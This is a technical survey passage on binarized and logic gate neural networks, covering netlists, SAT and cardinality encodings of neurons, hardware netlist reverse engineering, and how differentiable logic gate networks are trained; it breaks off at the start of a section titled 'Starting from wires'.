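# Binarized and logic gate networks: trained models in the form of circuits

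## Netlists, neural networks and what it means to reverse engineer them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written instructions. Most neural networks compute with continuous numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a number. A smaller family of networks works with bits. In a binarized network, the weights and the values that pass between units each take one of two values, usually −1 and +1. In a logic gate network, every unit is a logic gate such as AND or XOR, and training chooses which gate. After training, an engineer can write out either kind as a digital circuit.

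Researchers built these networks mainly to make models fast and efficient to run, but their form also bears on how well people can understand them. Nobody can tell how a large ordinary network reaches its outputs just by reading its weights, and research on this problem has made only partial progress. Hardware engineers have spent decades reverse engineering undocumented circuits, and their methods might apply to a trained model that is already a circuit. This raises the questions of whether those methods do apply, what such a model gives up in accuracy and size, and how much of the difficulty of understanding ordinary networks comes from their continuous values. Answering them draws on two fields with different vocabularies.

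### Gates, netlists and lookup tables

A Boolean function takes some number of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. A gate is a component that computes one Boolean function of a few bits, usually two. AND returns 1 when both inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. Take three input bits, s, a and b, and connect three gates:

```
g1  = s AND a
g2  = b AND (NOT s)
out = g1 OR g2
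```

When s is 1 the output equals a, and when s is 0 it equals b. Engineers call this circuit a multiplexer, because s selects which of two signals gets through. The three lines are also a complete netlist: a list of gates and the wires between them, with no names or hierarchy to say what any part is for. (Even the letter s, for "select", is a hint that a real netlist would not give.)

Fan-in is the number of inputs to a gate or neuron. Each gate above has a fan-in of 2, counting the one with the built-in NOT as a single gate. The whole circuit has three inputs, so it could also be stored as a table with eight entries, one for each input combination. A stored truth table used as a gate with several inputs is called a lookup table, or LUT. A LUT with k inputs holds 2^k bits, which is only 8 bits for k = 3 but about 10^30 for k = 100, far too many to store. LUTs are the main building blocks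 of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be changed by loading a new configuration file.

One function has many netlists. These gates also form a multiplexer, although neither of the inner wires carries a signal that appears inside the first version:

```
h1  = a XOR b
h2  = h1 AND s
out = h2 XOR b
```

Logic synthesis is the automatic rewriting of a circuit into a smaller or faster one that computes the same function, and it can turn either version into the other. A person who has learned to recognize one version may well miss the other. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of bits makes a Boolean formula true, can prove that the two circuits are equivalent. It is given a formula that is true when their outputs differ for the same input, and it finds that no assignment makes the formula true. Most solvers take the formula in conjunctive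 normal form (CNF), an AND of ORs.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through some nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The simplest case is the threshold neuron, which outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ τ

and 0 otherwise, where the w's are weights and τ is the threshold. With three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes the majority vote of three bits. No choice of weights makes a single threshold neuron into a multiplexer. Writing inputs in the order s, a, b, the output must be 1 for 110 and 001, and 0 for 101 and 010. Each pair adds up to one of every input, so the two pairs have the same total weighted sum, and one pair cannot lie wholly above the threshold while the other lies wholly below. Networks get round such limits by stacking neurons in layers. In the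 standard arrangement every neuron reads the whole previous layer, which gives it a fan-in of hundreds or thousands.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this word names a colour". Early work looked for one feature per neuron, but found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons mix several meanings. Each feature is stored as a direction in the space of the layer's activations. A layer of d neurons can fit only d directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles, and features stored this way interfere little if few are active at once. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution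 that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, citing a result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained network computes what it does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as translating the inner computations of neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, testing the guesses, and starting again if they fail. The first step is difficult because neurons, layers and the other components that designers put in are not natural units of meaning.

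The usual remedy is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, few of them active at a time. The result only approximates the original activations. According to Sharkey and colleagues, inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 degraded the model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The field also has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, so there is no agreed test for when reverse engineering is complete.

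### How engineers take a netlist apart

Hardware engineers can see every gate in a netlist and know exactly what it computes, but the netlist doesn't show how the designer organised the gates. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which introduced an open-source framework for analysing netlists, notes that they lack descriptive labels, module boundaries, and the hierarchy that relates modules to each other. Synthesis also discards data types. A designer writes "add these two 16-bit numbers", but the netlist holds only single bits, with nothing to mark which bits form a number or in what order.

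*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, 77 of them on netlists, and divides netlist reverse engineering into four steps. Partitioning groups the gates, for example by collecting all the bits of one register, or separates the datapath, which transforms data, from the control logic, which determines what happens when. Module identification then assigns a function to each group, often by matching it against a library of known circuits. In algorithmic recovery, the analyst combines the modules into a description of the whole computation over time. In sensemaking, the analyst interprets what that algorithm is for in its setting and why it has the form it has.

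In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) applied these steps to an FPGA inside the iPhone 7. They extracted its configuration file from Apple's public firmware and converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates, 3,241 of them LUTs. They partitioned the netlist partly by shared control signals, since multiplexers with the same select wire probably handle the bits of one number. To identify modules, they followed chains of carry gates, which tend to belong to adders and counters, and checked each candidate with an SMT solver, a relative of the SAT solver that also handles arithmetic. After much manual work, they had assigned 83% of the gates to some structure.

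The team could not work out the control logic through static analysis. So they recorded the signals that entered and left the chip in a working phone, replayed them in a simulation of the netlist, and watched which operations ran in which order. From this they wrote a Python script that reproduced the chip's recorded outputs. They now had the algorithm but lacked the knowledge to understand it, so they gave the script to a specialist in signal processing. The algorithm turned out to be a feedback controller for the small motor that imitates the click of a home button.

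All this took months. With the tools they developed along the way, Klix and colleagues needed only a few days for a second signal-processing design of about 1,000 gates, and they could compare the result with the original source. The tools handled over 95% of the gates automatically, but an outside expert still had to identify the circuit.

That division of labour is typical. Karadağ and colleagues find that most research addresses partitioning and module identification, while sensemaking is largely unexplored and still depends on manual analysis by experts. The tools are also less dependable than the number of papers suggests, as the survey team could reproduce the key results of seven of the 187 papers. Hardware engineering therefore offers only partly developed methods to anyone who hopes to borrow them.

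Another reason for caution is that hardware methods generally assume a netlist contains reusable modules. The iPhone chip had registers, adders and a controller because a designer put them there, and the analysts were reconstructing a design that had once existed in a source file. A learned netlist, meaning any netlist that results from training, has no source file. It may contain reusable modules because they help with the task, or it may not.

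### Three senses of "easier"

Calling one model easier to reverse engineer than another can mean at least three things: that a computer can be used to answer exact questions about it, that an analyst can recover its structure, or that someone can assign meaning to its parts.

The theory is most precise for exact questions. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) consider nine questions that a user might have about a model with a yes-or-no output. These include whether a rise in an applicant's income could ever turn an approved loan into a refused one, how many inputs fall into a class, and which few properties of an input suffice to fix the decision. They define the computational intelligibility of a family of models as the set of questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is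 bounded by a fixed power of the model's size. All nine questions can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees, which reach an answer through a sequence of tests on single properties, but none can for binarized networks unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

The same negative result holds for formulas written as an OR of ANDs, which Audemard and colleagues call arguably the simplest way to express a Boolean function in intuitive terms. A formula can therefore be easy to read even when questions about it are hard to answer. Rewriting such a formula as two-input gates adds little to its size, so the difficulty extends to netlists in general. However, these are worst-case results about whole families, and only experiments can show whether a solver will handle a particular trained network quickly.

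Recovering structure covers the hardware engineer's partitioning, module identification and algorithmic recovery. Netlists have an advantage here in principle, because an analyst who suspects that a group of gates is an adder can use a solver to prove it, although the analyst must first propose the right module. Interpretability researchers mostly have to intervene on a suspected mechanism and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues estimate that the sub-networks extracted this way typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

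The iPhone team had a working script but could not interpret it, so it still had to give the parts a meaning. In the three-gate example, a solver can confirm that the output is never 1 when a and b are both 0, and an analyst can recognise a multiplexer, but neither result shows that s stands for "the user is pressing the button". That meaning comes from what the wires connect to in the world. In a trained model, the parts may not have a convenient meaning. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently reuse concepts for which people have no word, and there is no reason why a network of gates should be different.

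### What sets a logic gate network apart

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced the type of gate network that most later work builds on. Each unit reads two bits and computes one of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits. The network has no weights, and four bits are enough to record what a unit does. The wiring is set at random at the start and stays fixed. To classify an image, the network divides its output bits into one group per class and picks the class whose group contains the most 1s. Gradient descent, the standard training method, needs smooth functions, so training uses a relaxation, which replaces each Boolean function with a smooth one on values between 0 and 1. After training, a step called hardening fixes each unit to its most probable gate. Any accuracy lost in this step is called the discretization gap.

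Such a network differs from an ordinary one in three respects that could each affect how readable it is.

Each wire carries 0 or 1, so an analyst doesn't have to work out how an activation of 0.37 differs in meaning from one of 0.41, and a solver can treat the network as a formula without rounding.

A truth table with four rows describes a two-input gate completely. The same table for a neuron that reads 1,000 bits would need 2^1000 rows, even if all its weights are −1 or +1.

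It also has a fixed set of operations. Of the 16 functions, two are constants, four copy or invert one of the inputs, and the other ten are familiar combinations such as AND, XOR and "a but not b". An ordinary neuron's weights determine which of a continuous range of functions it computes, and most of those functions have no name.

Other designs have some of these properties without the rest:

| Network | Values between units | Fan-in | What one unit computes |
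|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Continuous | Usually the whole previous layer | Weighted sum, then a nonlinear function |
| Sparse | Continuous | A subset of the previous layer | Weighted sum, then a nonlinear function |
| Binarized | Two values | Usually the whole previous layer | Sum with weights of −1 or +1, then a threshold |
| LUT network | Two values | A few, such as 4 or 6 | Any Boolean function of its inputs |
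| Logic gate network | Two values | 2 | One of 16 Boolean functions |

If a logic gate network proves more readable than an ordinary network, the comparison alone can't show which property is responsible, because the two networks differ in fan-in, wiring and the values their wires carry. Using bits may not be the reason. A wire in a logic gate network can be 1 both for pictures of dogs and for pictures of lorries, with later gates distinguishing the two, which would make it as polysemantic as any neuron. Sharkey and colleagues report that in many attempts to make the activations of ordinary networks more interpretable, superposition returned in another way. Isolating the effect of continuous values requires an experiment that holds fan-in and wiring constant and changes only the values the wires can carry.

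## Exact constructions: writing a binarized network as a Boolean formula

Binarized networks are older than logic gate networks and more like ordinary neural networks. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers in which nearly all weights and activations were +1 or −1. Training kept a real-valued copy of every weight, and the finished network used only the signs of these copies. Restricting the values this way lets a chip multiply with single-bit operations and turns every neuron into a count. There are well-established ways to write a count as a formula or a circuit.

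### A neuron that counts

Take a neuron with n inputs and n weights, each +1 or −1. The product of an input and its weight is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they don't. If p inputs agree with their weights, the other n − p disagree, and the weighted sum is p − (n − p) = 2p − n. The neuron fires, meaning that it outputs +1, when this sum plus a bias b is at least 0:

2p − n + b ≥ 0, or equivalently p ≥ (n − b)/2

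If +1 means true and −1 means false, an input x with weight +1 agrees when x is true, and an input x with weight −1 agrees when NOT x is true. Each of these conditions is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. The neuron therefore fires when at least k of its n literals are true, where k is (n − b)/2 rounded up.

Suppose a neuron has five inputs, weights (+, −, +, +, −) and b = 0. The threshold of 2.5 rounds up to 3, so the neuron fires when at least three of x1, NOT x2, x3, x4 and NOT x5 hold.

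Most binarized networks also contain batch normalization, a step that rescales each neuron's sum s to keep training stable. It computes

z = α(s − μ)/σ + γ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s in the training data, and α and γ are a learned scale and shift. The neuron then outputs the sign of z. All four numbers are constants once training ends. If α is positive, z is at least 0 exactly when s + (σγ/α − μ) is at least 0, so the expression in brackets simply joins the bias b.

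*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with weights (+, −), a bias of −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The combined bias is about 1.27, so p must be at least 0.37. Since p is a whole number, this is the same as requiring p to be at least 1, and the neuron computes exactly "x1 OR NOT x2". Hardware designers use the same reduction. In *FINN* (2016), a framework for running binarized networks on FPGAs, normalization followed by the sign takes 40 LUTs, 55 one-bit registers and 2 arithmetic blocks, whereas the equivalent threshold takes 6 LUTs.

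Training can also make the scale α negative. Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the neuron now fires when p is at most (n − b)/2, rounded down. Narodytska and colleagues mention only the change in rounding, but the inequality must change too, as *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) spells out. With a negative scale and b = 0, the example neuron fires when at most two of its five literals are true, which is the same as at least three of NOT x1, x2, NOT x3, NOT x4 and x5 being true. Flipping all the weights therefore restores the usual "at least" form. If α = 0, the neuron is a constant.

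### Listing the clauses

A SAT solver usually needs this condition in CNF, in which each OR of literals is called a clause. At least three of five literals are true exactly when no three of them are all false. There are ten ways to choose three literals from five, and each choice gives one clause:

```
(x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3)        (x1 OR x4 OR NOT x5)
(x1 OR NOT x2 OR x4)        (NOT x2 OR x3 OR x4)
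(x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT x5)    (NOT x2 OR x3 OR NOT x5)
(x1 OR x3 OR x4)            (NOT x2 OR x4 OR NOT x5)
(x1 OR x3 OR NOT x5)        (x3 OR x4 OR NOT x5)
```

On their own, these clauses require the neuron to fire. To pass its output to the next layer, the formula needs a variable y that is true exactly when the neuron fires. Adding NOT y to each of the ten clauses ensures that y is true only if at least three of the literals are true. Ten more clauses ensure that y is true whenever at least three of them are.

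This list is short, but the number of clauses grows rapidly with the number of inputs. In general, "at least k of n" needs one clause for every set of n − k + 1 literals. For "at least 51 of 101" that makes C(101, 51) clauses, or about 2 × 10^29. No other set of clauses over the same variables is smaller, because every input with exactly 50 true literals must violate some clause, and no correct clause can exclude two such inputs. There are about 2 × 10^29 of these inputs. Neurons in real networks often have several hundred inputs.

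### Counting with auxiliary variables

The remedy is to name intermediate results with auxiliary variables, which appear in the formula but are not inputs of the function. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, require that, for every input, the function is true exactly when some setting of the auxiliary variables satisfies the formula.

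The simplest scheme is the sequential counter. It goes through the literals in order and keeps a running total, with a variable r(i, j) that means "at least j of the first i literals are true". That can happen in two ways. Either the first i − 1 literals already included j true ones, or they included at least j − 1 and literal i is true as well:

r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) OR (literal i AND r(i−1, j−1))

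Four short clauses enforce this equation. Writing r for r(i, j), a for r(i−1, j), c for r(i−1, j−1) and l for literal i, they are:

```
(NOT r OR a OR l)
(NOT r OR a OR c)
(r OR NOT a)
(r OR NOT l OR NOT c)
```

Give the example neuron the input (+, +, +, −, −), which agrees with the weights in positions 1, 3 and 5. The counter then fills in as follows:

| Literal | Value | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far | At least 3 so far |
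|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT x5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right entry is the neuron's output. The table has n × k entries, so "at least 51 of 101" now takes about 5,000 auxiliary variables and 20,000 clauses.

When k is close to n/2, the sequential counter still grows with the square of n. Storing the total as a binary number, instead of using a separate variable for each possible value, makes the growth linear. Krapivin and colleagues report that an encoding Carsten Sinz published in 2005 needs 7n − 3⌊log n⌋ − 6 clauses and 2n − 2 auxiliary variables, and is still the smallest known when k is large relative to n. For 101 inputs, it needs 683 clauses and 200 auxiliary variables, not counting the clauses that would link the result to an output variable.

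A larger formula is sometimes faster to solve than a smaller one. A solver's fastest inference is unit propagation, which applies when all but one of the literals in a clause are false, so the last one must be true. Unlike Sinz's compact encoding, some larger encodings guarantee that unit propagation alone finds every value forced by the assignments made so far. Solver designers have tended to regard this guarantee as essential, although preliminary experiments by Krapivin and colleagues cast doubt on that.

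The method works for any circuit, not just counters. Assigning a variable to each gate's output and adding the few clauses that describe the gate turns the whole netlist into a CNF formula of proportional size. *A Near-Linear Element-Kernel for d-Hitting Set* (2026), a paper on an unrelated combinatorial problem, proves as a lemma that a linear number of clauses, each with at most three literals, is enough to encode a count.

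### The first complete encodings

Two groups translated whole networks at about the same time in 2017. Narodytska and colleagues used a sequential counter for each neuron and joined the layers with AND. Their inputs were MNIST images of handwritten digits, and an extra normalization and sign step at the front of the network reduced each grey pixel to one bit.

The output layer needs separate treatment because it has no sign function. It gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. When one class's score is subtracted from another's, inputs to which both classes give the same weight cancel out, and the remaining inputs all count double. "Class 3 scores higher than class 8" is therefore another statement of the form "at least k of these literals are true", and a class is the prediction if it scores higher than each of the others.

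The network had four hidden layers with 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. The formulas, which also encoded the question of whether small changes to an image could alter its class, averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. They are so big because of the neurons' counters. In the second layer, 100 neurons each read 200 bits, and with thresholds near 100 their counters alone would have 100 × 200 × 100 = 2 million entries before simplification.

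Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, built a circuit first. They described each neuron as a hardware module that compares inputs with weights, counts the matches and checks the total against a threshold. They wired these modules together and added one for the property being checked, so that the combined circuit's single output was 1 only if the network showed the unwanted behaviour. They then used Yosys and ABC, two standard logic synthesis tools, to turn the circuit into CNF. This method produces a netlist, the form hardware tools expect, as an intermediate step.

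Their main contribution was to share work between neurons. All the neurons in a layer read the same inputs, so two neurons with the same weights on some of those inputs get the same partial count for them. Suppose a second neuron has weights (+, −, +, −, +). It matches the example neuron on the first three inputs, so both neurons can use one small circuit that counts how many of x1, NOT x2 and x3 are true. Cheng and colleagues call this a factoring. If a group of neurons has the same weights on a set of inputs, the saving is the number of neurons minus one, times the number of inputs, which here is 1 × 3 = 3.

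Finding the best factoring is NP-hard, even if only one factoring is allowed, so they used a greedy search. For each neuron in turn, it picks the factoring that saves the most, using only weights that no earlier factoring has used. This halved the solving time in most of their tests. Convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights called filters across an image, allow a simpler kind of sharing. A 3 × 3 filter with binary weights has only 2^9 = 512 possible forms, and Courbariaux and colleagues found that 42% of the filters in one of their networks were unique.

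Sharing makes the circuit harder to reverse engineer. In the plain circuit, every neuron is a separate block containing a recognisable counter. After factoring, some blocks belong to several neurons because some weights happened to match, which need not reflect any common purpose. An analyst who received only the factored netlist would have to undo the factoring to find the neurons.

### One line per neuron

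More recent work avoids the expansion into clauses. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) write each neuron as a conditional cardinality constraint, which has the form

y ⇔ (l1 + l2 + … + ln ≥ k)

where each l is a literal, true counts as 1, and y is the neuron's output. Their file format gives each neuron one line. With its output numbered as variable 6, the example neuron is:

```
b 1 -2 3 4 -5 0 3 6 0
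```

The letter b marks a neuron. The next five numbers are its literals, with a minus sign for NOT, and a 0 ends the list. The threshold, 3, and the output variable, 6, follow the 0.

The solver works on the line directly, an approach Jia and Rinard introduced in 2020. For each neuron, it tracks how many literals are true and how many are undecided. The output must be true once at least k literals are true, and false once the true and undecided literals together number fewer than k. The solver can also use these counts to infer inputs from a known output. This approach is faster and keeps the formula small. Yang and colleagues note that a CNF encoding can easily reach millions of variables and clauses for a network with only a few hundred neurons, which would take a few hundred lines in their format.

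The short format also shows how little the translation explains. The line lists the signs of the weights and a threshold, which the trained network already contained. It is readable with five inputs, but with 784 it requires at least about 393 pixel conditions to hold, which tells a person no more than the row of weights does.

### The cost in gates

The size of the netlist depends mainly on how many gates it takes to count bits. A full adder uses five two-input gates to add three bits and return their total as a two-bit binary number. It replaces three wires with two, so reducing n bits to a binary total takes almost n full adders, or about 5n gates. Comparing the total with a fixed threshold takes only a few more. The weights add no gates, because a weight of +1 is a plain wire and a weight of −1 is an inverter that the next gate can absorb.

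An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a neuron that reads one bit per pixel takes about 3,900 gates, and a layer of 1,000 such neurons takes about 3.9 million before any sharing. Better adders reduce this only slightly. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (2021) describes an 8-gate block that replaces two chained full adders, which lowers the number of gates per neuron to about 4.5n. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (2025) proves an upper bound of 4.5n − 2m gates, where m is the number of bits in the total, which gives 3.5 million for this layer.

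The same layer has 784,000 one-bit weights, so the netlist is a much longer description than the weights. One neuron has nearly as many gates as the whole iPhone chip that Klix and colleagues analysed, although most of that chip's gates were LUTs, which can do more than a two-input gate. The raw gate count overstates the difficulty of analysing the layer, because the layer contains 1,000 copies of one counter that differ only in their inverters and thresholds, while the iPhone netlist contained many different structures. An analyst could identify the counter once and convert the netlist back into rows of weights, provided that no synthesis tool had merged the copies.

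### What exactness is worth

Narodytska and colleagues describe their encoding as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network. It was the first that a solver could use, but every network that runs on digital hardware, binarized or not, has an exact Boolean representation. A computer stores a floating-point number as 16 or 32 bits, and it adds and multiplies with fixed circuits. Copying out those circuits for one pass through an ordinary network gives a netlist that reproduces every output bit, rounding included.

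Binarization makes the circuit much smaller. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Even when the weight is known in advance, so that the roughly half of its digits that are 0 need no additions, multiplying by it in the straightforward way takes about 11 additions of 24-bit numbers. At five gates per full adder, that is roughly 1,300 gates per weight, not counting circuitry for exponents or rounding. A binarized neuron uses about five gates per weight. The 784-by-1,000 layer would need over a billion gates in floating point, compared with 3.9 million when binarized.

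Binarization also makes the circuit more regular, because each layer repeats a single operation. The order in which the bits are added doesn't affect the count. Floating-point sums do depend on the order, because each addition rounds, so the same weights can correspond to slightly different netlists on different machines. Verifiers for ordinary networks generally ignore this rounding, and Jia and Rinard point out that one can therefore construct inputs that fool a network an "exact" verifier has certified as safe. Binarized networks avoid this mismatch because the formula and the running program compute the same function.

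An exact formula can still be hard to analyse. Cheng and colleagues prove that checking a binarized network for unwanted behaviour is NP-complete by translating formulas into networks. For example, the clause "x3 OR NOT x5 OR x6" becomes a neuron that computes −x3 + x5 − x6 − 2. If the clause is false, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the neuron fires. If any literal is true, the sum is at most −1 and the neuron stays off. One layer of such neurons can represent any formula with three literals per clause, and some input leaves them all off exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Even a one-layer binarized network can therefore be as hard to analyse as an arbitrary formula, which is consistent with the negative results of Audemard and colleagues.

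### Layers that stay continuous

The construction so far assumes that everything between the input and the final scores is binary, which is not true of the most accurate binarized networks. Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026) note in *PiC-BNN* that typical designs keep batch normalization, the output layer and sometimes the input layer in full precision. *SURGE* (2026), a training method for binarized networks, follows this practice. Its version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, keeps real values in the first layer, the last layer and the shortcuts, which carry values around a layer and add them back afterwards. Its version of the language model BERT keeps the final classifier and two of the three embedding tables in full precision.

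Some of these exceptions are harmless. Batch normalization folds into a threshold wherever a sign function directly follows it. Inputs with 8 bits per pixel can also be handled exactly. Courbariaux and colleagues treat each pixel as eight separate bits worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the neuron computes a weighted count, which takes a larger circuit. Jia and Rinard instead round the pixels to a few levels and represent each level by the number of 1s in a short string of bits, which keeps the count unweighted.

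In the output layer, batch normalization may scale each class's score differently. Comparing two classes is then no longer a matter of counting equally weighted bits. Jia and Rinard solve this problem by using one scale for the whole layer, and this did not reduce accuracy in their test.

Real-valued shortcuts are a bigger obstacle. The next layer receives a sum of real numbers from several earlier layers, and no single integer threshold can replace that sum. Such a network still has a netlist, but it contains floating-point adders alongside the counters and loses much of the advantage in size and regularity. Fully binary networks work on small tasks. Harary and colleagues built a chip with no full-precision operations that classifies 95.2% of MNIST digits correctly. The compact formulas in this section describe networks of that kind, but only parts of the larger models usually called binarized.

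## How gradient descent trains a netlist

A binarized network becomes a netlist only when someone expands its neurons into counters, whereas a logic gate network consists of gates from the start. Gradient descent can't choose those gates directly, because it works by small adjustments and no small adjustment turns AND into another gate. Petersen and colleagues therefore train a blend of all the possible gates in every unit and pick one of them at the end. Most later work fixes problems caused by the blending or the final choice.

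### Inputs and wiring

Gates take bits as input, so the first step is to turn each image into bits. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, one threshold per pixel is enough. Colour photographs need more detail, and the usual solution is a thermometer code, which compares each value with several thresholds and produces one bit per comparison. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. Three thresholds per value therefore give 9,216 input wires. For their larger models, Petersen and colleagues used 31 thresholds, which gives 95,232 wires.

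Ordinary binary notation would store the same 32 levels in five bits, but thermometer bits are easier to interpret for anyone analysing the finished netlist. Each input wire has a clear meaning, such as "the red value at this pixel is above one half", whereas the last digit of a binary number flips back and forth as the pixel gets brighter.

The fixed random wiring connects each unit in the first layer to two input wires, and each later unit to two outputs of the layer before. A program can regenerate the wiring from a random seed, so a stored model doesn't need to include it. Because each unit has only two inputs, an output depends on at most 2^4 = 16 input bits after four layers, and at most 64 after six. At these depths, no single output can depend on all 784 pixels of a digit image, so the final decision has to combine many outputs that each depend on only some of the pixels.

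### Blending sixteen gates

During training, wires carry numbers between 0 and 1, and each of the 16 two-input functions has a relaxation that accepts such numbers. Six of them show the pattern:

| Gate | Relaxation | Value at a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.72 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.98 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 |
| a AND NOT b | a − ab | 0.18 |
| a (pass-through) | a | 0.90 |
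| NOT (a AND b) | 1 − ab | 0.28 |

Each formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent random bits that are 1 with probabilities a and b. When a and b are 0 or 1, the formula reproduces the truth table. For values in between, the inputs may not be independent, because two wires can depend on the same pixel. If both wires carry the same signal, for example, their XOR is always 0, but the formula gives 0.5 at a = b = 0.5.

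A unit has 16 adjustable parameters, w₀ to w₁₅, one for each gate. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the unit outputs the weighted average of all 16 relaxed gates:

output = Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b), where pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

Suppose training has brought a unit to AND with probability 0.6, OR with 0.3 and XOR with 0.1, and the other 13 gates have negligible probability. On inputs 0.9 and 0.8 it outputs

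0.6 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.752

Now the output changes smoothly with the parameters. A small increase in wᵢ changes the output at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − output), so a gate gains weight when moving the output toward that gate's value would reduce the error. On inputs 1 and 0, the example unit outputs 0.4. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent raises the parameters for OR (rate 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18) and XOR (0.06) and lowers the one for AND (−0.24). Over many images, one gate usually ends up with most of the weight.

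### Votes and hardening

A network with 1,000 output units and ten classes assigns 100 units to each class. During training, the sum of a class's 100 values, divided by a constant, is used like a class score in an ordinary classifier. In the finished network, the score is the number of 1s among the 100 bits. This allows 101 different scores and reduces the ties that would be common with one bit per class. Counting the 1s requires extra circuitry, here a seven-bit counter for each class. In the basic method, these counters are the only part of the netlist that a person designed, so they are the part most likely to match a module in a hardware engineer's library.

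Hardening then replaces each blend with its most probable gate. Engineers can also delete units that affect no output and simplify the remaining logic. Petersen and colleagues counted the gates in one trained CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 units and found that constants were rare. AND, OR and their negations were especially common in the first layer, pass-throughs and inverters in the middle layers, and XOR and its negation in the last.

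### Where the discretization gap comes from

The example unit hardens to AND, which changes its answers:

| a | b | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Later layers can magnify the change caused by rounding 0.4 down to 0. Suppose an OR gate reads two units that each output 0.4. The relaxed OR gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.64, which is closer to 1 than to 0, while the hardened OR gives 0. Class scores can shift too. If 100 output units for one class all output 0.4, they add 40 to its score during training and nothing after rounding. Training doesn't directly penalize these changes, because the loss is computed only on the relaxed network.

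The change has two parts. On inputs 0.9 and 0.8, replacing the blend with a relaxed AND moves the output from 0.752 to 0.72, which is the selection gap. Replacing the inputs with the bits 1 and 1 then moves the output to 1, which is the computation gap. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) credits Youngsung Kim with separating the two gaps.

The total effect is slight in small networks. Petersen and colleagues' networks lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, since most units had nearly settled on one gate by the end of training. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports drops of 0.17 points on MNIST and 1.31 on CIFAR-10 for networks trained in the same way, with six layers of 64,000 units each. The drop was larger in deeper networks.

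### Why deep networks fail to train

The 16 gates form eight pairs, each a gate and its negation. The outputs of each pair average to 0.5, so an equal blend of all 16 gates outputs 0.5 for any input. The original method draws the 16 starting parameters at random, which produces a roughly equal blend. After a few layers, nearly every wire carries a value close to 0.5, and almost no information about the image remains.

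*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel et al., 2025) shows that the gradient shrinks for a related reason as it propagates backward. The derivative of a unit's output with respect to one of its inputs is a sum over the eight pairs of a gate and its negation. Each pair contributes the difference between its two probabilities, multiplied by the gate's slope with respect to that input. With random starting parameters, these differences are small and as often negative as positive, so the contributions largely cancel.

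*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reports that each unit multiplies the gradient by only 0.1 to 0.2 at the start of training, so less than 0.01% remains after six layers. Rüttgers and colleagues measured a gradient of about 10^−34 after 40 layers. The early layers of a deep network therefore receive almost no gradient, and training has little influence on which gates they have after hardening.

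### Starting from wires

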